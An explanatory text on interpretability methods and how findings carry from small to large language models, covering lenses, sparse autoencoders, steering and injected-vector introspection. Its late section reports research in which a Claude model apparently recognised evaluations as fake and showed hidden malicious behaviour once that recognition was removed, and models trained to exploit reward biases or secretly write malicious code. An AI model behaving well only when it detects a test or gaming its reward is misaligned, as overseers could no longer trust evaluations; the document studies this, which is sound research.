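| The lens shows the answer, but patching does nothing | Later layers don't use it at that position, or it is only one of several inputs they need | Patch other positions, then several together |
| Steering works, but ablation does nothing | Either a backup or a dormant pathway | Denoise with natural values and compare with the whole activation |
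| The label fits, but ablation does nothing | The latent isn't used for this task, or other latents share the feature | Ablate related latents together |

Lincroft and colleagues report a mild example of the first kind. At the word "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20. But when they copied that activation into the Colosseum prompt, the model answered "Paris".

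A latent can also be active in the right place while the model gives the wrong answer. In *Watch a Language Model Think*, GPT-2 completed "Water boils at a temperature of" with 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit while a latent labelled as temperature in degrees was active. A latent for the topic of temperature needn't contain the boiling point of water. To find the error, you would look for the right number with the lens, then compare this prompt with similar ones that the model completes correctly. The same page attributes a repeated Spanish phrase to four latents that take turns being active. But latents that respond to particular words will take turns whenever those words repeat, so only an ablation could show that they cause the repetition.

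Datta and colleagues studied a larger disagreement in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters counting letters in words. Probes at the end of the word predicted the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, but the models' answers were close to chance. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and that the last layers then suppress it. The probes support the first of the four claims, that the information is present. They don't show that the models had computed a count to use as an answer, because the probes may have learned to work out the count from information about the letters.

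The lens analysis covered only wrong answers, which further weakens the evidence for suppression. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, nearly always answers "1". If its last layers promote "1" whatever the word, they will lower the right answer's probability when the count is 2 or 3 and raise it when the count is 1. Running the lens on words where "1" is correct would show whether the last layers do this or suppress correct counts.

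## What results from small models show about larger ones

Most people who study a small model hope to learn something about larger ones. Suppose you find that a sentiment vector works best on GPT-2 small at layer 6 with c = 0.5, and that the text breaks down at higher strengths. You may be able to build a sentiment vector for a far larger model in the same way, and you may again find that moderate steering works and strong steering breaks the text. Layer 6 and c = 0.5 probably won't carry over, partly because a larger model may have 80 layers. A latent's number won't carry over either, because latent 7029 of one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 7029 of another.

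### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job in both |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
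| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | It works with the same kinds of other components |
| Configurational | It corresponds to a similar region or shape in the weights or activations |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The other axes give more detail about how alike the two components are. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They perform the same function in models of various sizes, develop at similar times, tend to appear at similar relative depths, and rely on another head that attends to the previous token.

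Trott tested two of the axes on a simpler component, the head that attends to the token just before the current one ("1-back attention"). If A(i, j) is the attention a head pays from token i to token j, its score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

The models were Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, each in nine versions that differ only in their random seed. Trott scored every head at 16 points in training, using ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

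In models of all four sizes, strong 1-back attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher.

The location was much less consistent. In Pythia 14M, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the layer varied even more across model sizes. A layer number from one training run can therefore be wrong even for another model with the same size, design and training data.

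These conditions favoured agreement, since the component is simple and all the models learned from the same text. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. The result supports claims such as "models like this develop such heads early in training", and is a good reason to search for the layer again in every new model.

### Sparse autoencoders from one layer to GPT-4

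Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of a procedure that carried over from small models to larger ones. In 2023, researchers were training them on a one-layer transformer and on small Pythia models, and did not yet know whether they would work on much larger models. Within eight months of Anthropic's one-layer study, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model, as reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did the same for GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

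| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest dictionary | 34 million | 16 million |
| Activation rule | ReLU with L1 | TopK |
| Depth | Halfway | Five-sixths |
| Dead latents | 65% | 7% |

Neither group needed a new kind of autoencoder. Much of the extra work went into engineering problems that are mild at small scale, such as dead latents. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents rose from 2% in a dictionary of 1 million latents to 65% in one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% by adding an auxiliary loss for dead latents and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

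Some patterns also held across model sizes. The number of tokens needed to finish training a sparse autoencoder grew with the number of latents to the power of about 0.6 on GPT-2 small and 0.65 on GPT-4. Doubling the number of latents therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tokens on GPT-2 small and 1.6 times as many on GPT-4. The GPT-2 small exponent would have been a decent estimate of the GPT-4 one.

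With 32 active latents per token, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents in total to reach the same reconstruction error. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary, its next-token loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage.

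Templeton and colleagues also found latents of a kind that GPT-2 small could not have. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in pictures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Many others each respond to a single concept in several languages. Some relate to lying or dangerous content, but Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these, because a model that represents lies isn't necessarily lying.

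There is less evidence about the quality of the latents than about scale. Templeton and colleagues chose their four main examples because they were easy to interpret. Gao and colleagues say that many activations of randomly chosen latents, especially in GPT-4, don't yet have a single clear meaning. The tests with frozen decoders and different seeds came later and covered models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Both projects therefore showed that you can train a sparse autoencoder on a very large model and find interesting latents in it, but the doubts about whether latents match the model's own features apply to very large models too.

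Directions found in a small model can sometimes be used in a larger one if they are translated first. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit a linear map plus a constant from one model's residual stream to another's. Starting a larger model's autoencoder from a translated one reduced the compute needed to train it by up to 50%, and translated probes and steering vectors worked well. Features related to meaning transferred noticeably differently from those related to the structure of text. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same idea to steering a larger model with vectors from a smaller one of the same family. Both methods save compute, but fitting the map still requires access to the larger model's activations.

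### GPT-2 small next to Gemma 2 9B

The learner who studied arithmetic latents in GPT-2 small repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times as large. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* uses the same 688 short texts for both models, and each topic is written in two or three forms.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the specialist latents for two forms of a topic (Jaccard) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
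| Cosine similarity, same topic in different forms | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity, different topics | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Share of latents active on a text | About 1% | 7–38% |
| Tested layers where texts group by topic | All | Only the last |

In the first three rows, the general pattern the learner found earlier also holds for Gemma. The most selective latents follow the form of a text, while the full set of latents groups texts by topic.

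The fourth row is harder to believe. Even in a dictionary with 16,000 latents, 7–38% would be roughly 1,100 to 6,000 latents active on one short text, which is more than a working Gemma Scope dictionary should give. Unreliable latents at the start marker could be one cause, and the two sets of dictionaries were also trained with different methods. The learner attributes the difference to denser representations in Gemma, but the dictionaries or the code may explain more of it. If so, the same problem would affect the second and third rows, because texts that share thousands of active latents will look similar whatever their topic.

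The last row covers only four layers in each model, all in the second half. The comparison also can't show that size caused any of the differences, because it uses one model of each size, and the models come from different developers and years. The learner claims only moderate confidence that the findings apply to other models, which seems reasonable for the pattern but too high for the numbers.

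### Whether larger models are harder to steer

Two studies of Llama models seem to disagree about this. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, built mean-difference vectors for refusing harmful requests and added them at every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models. The largest effect at any layer got smaller as the models got bigger. They summarise this with a formula, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

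peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

It gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so nearly all of the decline comes between the two smaller models. The formula also has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to three models, so its curve can pass through all three points exactly. The good fit is therefore no evidence that a fourth model would lie on the curve. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra layers of a larger model "drown out" the vector, but they didn't test this, and they studied only refusal.

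Hao and colleagues found that steering had the same peak effect on Llama 3 70B as on the 8B model. The larger model's text also stayed coherent at higher steering strengths. They describe its curve of effect against strength as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller model's.

The curve would also look stretched if the same raw strength were a smaller push in the larger model. But the larger model was more fragile on Hao and colleagues' own test of general knowledge. At strength 2, a vector from 89 pairs slightly raised the 8B model's score but lowered the 70B model's by 8.4%. With a single pair, the 70B model's score fell by 60%, about twice as much as the 8B model's.

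### An audit of 17 models

Wu and colleagues made the most careful comparison, using 17 models from five families with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. They first applied a raw vector at a raw strength to one fixed layer and measured the probability of the target's first token. With this simple method, the effect rose steadily with size across five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, so steering looked like an ability that emerges with scale.

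They then switched to the method described earlier, with relative strengths, settings chosen on other concepts, and a matched control for each target. A concept passed if its vector favoured its own words, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that passed at a fixed layer and strength | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
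| Concepts that passed at settings chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Average effect at those settings (log-probability) | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

Only the first row could be read as a decline with model size, but it comes from a smaller set of concepts, and its fixed layer was too early for every one of these models. In the last row, the effect is clearly above zero at every size and shows no significant trend. Its slope is +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73).

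Steering also worked on all five models between 24B and 72B, with average effects from 4.5 to 22.9. Wu and colleagues tried fewer settings on these models, which come from several families, so they use the results only to show that the effect persists at this scale. Running the 32B model at lower numerical precision made little difference.

The audit doesn't rule out an effect of size. Wu and colleagues say that the interval still allows a moderate rise, and that excluding a slope of 0.3 would take three or four times as many concepts or models. Their interval reflects only the choice of concepts, so the uncertainty about models in general is larger. A straight line through the five averages in the table has nearly the same slope, 0.30, but treating the models as the sample gives an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. The averages differ too much between neighbouring sizes for five models to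 show a trend, and testing more concepts wouldn't fix that.

It is also unclear which part of the simple measurement created the apparent growth. When Wu and colleagues kept the raw units and the fixed layer but used the better score, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. This slope is no longer significant, but it is about as steep as the corrected one. "The trend disappears" here means that the interval includes zero, not that the line is flat.

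Other differences were larger than any trend with size. On Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas such as freedom. Model family also mattered in the audit's other experiments. Neurons that respond most to a particular number, such as 17, were common among the best number neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare in Qwen. A linear probe could recover the latitude and longitude of cities from all 17 models, the most general pattern in the audit. The probe experiment was also the only one of the four that involved neither intervention nor selection of neurons.

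Ali and colleagues studied a different behaviour in chat models, so the audit doesn't refute their result. But they didn't scale their vectors to the length of each model's activations, so the decline they found may have the same cause as the growth in the audit's first measurement.

### Recovering from steering in mid-answer

A larger model may also respond to steering in ways that a small one doesn't. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them with an unrelated latent. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a latent for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the steering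 was still on.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of about 4,900 answers. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B, did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts were about equally bad, which makes the comparison fairer than using a fixed raw strength.

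Reading the off-topic text is enough to make the model restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it restarted more often than with steering, in 7.0–13.5% of cases. This is evidence against the idea that the model restarts because it detects the disturbance inside itself.

Why the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. Steered continuations scored 54.5 for relevance after the model's own correction, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening of the same length, and 8.7 with no opening. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random latents didn't lower it.

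Size is only one possible reason for the gap between the models. The 70B model was also trained differently, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size and training. They counted only recoveries that the model announced in words, so a small model that returned to the topic without saying so would have scored zero.

### Detecting an injected vector

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a steering vector in only some trials. The models sometimes reported the injection and named the concept before it could have appeared in their own text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

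Open models can sometimes detect concepts injected into their activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested a Qwen and a Llama model on 821 concepts. Both models often reported the injection, and neither reported one in 80 control trials where nothing was injected. But they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common answer. This suggests they could detect something unusual without being able to identify it.

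The simplest version of the test, asking a model whether it detects an injected thought, is useless on smaller models because the injection can make the model more likely to say "yes" even to unrelated questions. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that a strong injection in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised "yes" over "no" by 3.19 logits when they asked whether it had detected an injected thought. The same injection raised "yes" by 3.22 logits when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

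They then asked the model which of ten sentences had received the injection, a question it couldn't answer correctly just by tending to say "yes". It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, when the injection came in the early layers, but did no better than chance from about layer 8 onwards.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) repeated the test on six models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. At the best layer and strength, every model with at least 2 billion parameters did better than chance, but Llama 3.2 1B did not. They then trained the Llama models on examples of the task. The table gives the average accuracy over all the layers and strengths tested, where chance is 10%.

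| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Before training, you could have concluded that a model needs at least 2 billion parameters to do this. After training, the smallest model had the highest average. (The strengths were in raw units, so the same number wasn't necessarily the same disturbance in each model.)

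Hahami and colleagues believe the training unlocked an existing capacity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects to this kind of inference, because fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability. It also questions whether detecting an injection amounts to introspection, since a model could be sensitive to anything irregular without representing its own states. Finding the odd sentence out of ten seems especially open to that interpretation.

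### Why a missing ability is weak evidence

A behaviour that doesn't appear in a small model may be absent, rare, or hidden by the test. In *Latent Introspection*, rewording the prompt raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate for injections from 0.3% to 39.9%. Someone who had tried only the first prompt could have concluded that the model was unable to detect them.

Detecting a rare behaviour takes many trials. If a small model recovered from steering in 3.8% of answers, as Llama 3.3 70B did, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no recoveries in 50 answers. You would need 78 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

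The fine-tuning result also shows that a model can fail at a task because its training didn't require it, so such a failure doesn't establish that a network of that size can't do the task. Even strong evidence that a small model lacks an ability doesn't show whether a larger one has it.

### The case for and against small models

The best argument for studying small models is that researchers can run controls on them. Trott studied 36 models at 16 points in training each, or 576 sets of weights, on a 2022 Mac laptop. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to see which latents recurred. Nobody outside the company that built a frontier model could do either with it, and repeating its full training with nine seeds would be extremely expensive. Anyone who doubts a result on a small model can download the same weights and run everything again.

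The argument against studying small models is that they may lack the abilities researchers want to explain. GPT-2 small can't add, so it has no method of addition to find. The GPT-2 family also has peculiarities that affect the tools themselves, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 but better on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Training matters as much as size. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, compares a Claude model with its own base version, which had learned only to predict text. After the later training, reactions such as empathy or safety concerns became readable while the model was still processing the user's message. Base models like GPT-2 never had that training, so a small chat model is a better stand-in for studying such reactions than a base model ten times its size.

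Warnings about methods probably apply to larger models more often than discoveries about mechanisms do. If labels score well on a small model with random weights, the scoring method is flawed, and using a larger model won't fix it. Heap and colleagues found that the problem was worse in a larger model. By contrast, the finding that a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies names is known to apply only to that model until someone finds a similar head in another.

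### Reading and editing a frontier model

In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues show how Anthropic now uses successors of the beginner's methods. They applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves badly when given the opportunity. Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the readings even when the model's output didn't mention them.

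The readings also contained "fake" and "fictional" in some tests, a sign that the model had classified the situation as artificial. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. This is the most useful result of the group because the researchers tested how the representations affected behaviour, as well as reading them. An ordinary evaluation would pass a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

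In two other models, which researchers had trained to misbehave, the lens showed words related to the hidden aim. One model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score models during training, and its readings included "reward" and "bias". The other was disposed to write malicious code, and its readings included "secretly" and "trick". These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to pick out such words from many readings, some of them meaningless.

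The steps were the same as on GPT-2, but none relied on a layer or latent found in a small model.

### What a replication across sizes needs

Suppose the invented pattern from the sentiment experiment were real, and a vector for positive sentiment made GPT-2 small more negative after a negation such as "The film was not". Running the same script on one large model would not be enough to show whether this holds for other sizes.

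1. **Several sizes from one family, then a second family.** Pythia is a good start, because its models up to 410M come in nine seeds each. If two seeds of one size differ as much as two sizes do, you can't attribute the difference to size.
2. **A task that every model can do without steering.** If the smallest model ignores negation anyway, a floor effect would look like a failure to replicate.
3. **A new vector and a new search in each model.** The claim is about the pattern, so each model should get its own best layer and strength, chosen on prompts that you don't use for the final test. Strength should again be a fraction of the activation's length.
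4. **The whole range of strengths.** Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chats with steering in agents that use tools. In all five cases that could be scored, steering looked stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others. Comparing two model sizes at a single strength has the same problem. It is better to report the largest effect and the strength that gives half of it as separate results. In Pinto's chats, that half-way strength was 4.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,320 for Gemma 3 12B, which shows how little raw units mean.
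5. **The same controls at every size.** Random vectors can do more damage in one model than in another, so a control from GPT-2 small can't stand in for one from Pythia 2.8B.
6. **An interval that counts models.** A thousand prompts on each of five models give a precise answer about those five, but they are still a sample of five.

It also helps to decide beforehand what would count against the pattern, such as the effect having the same sign in fewer than seven of the eight Pythia sizes. If the pattern then appears in only six, the researcher will find it harder to dismiss the other two.
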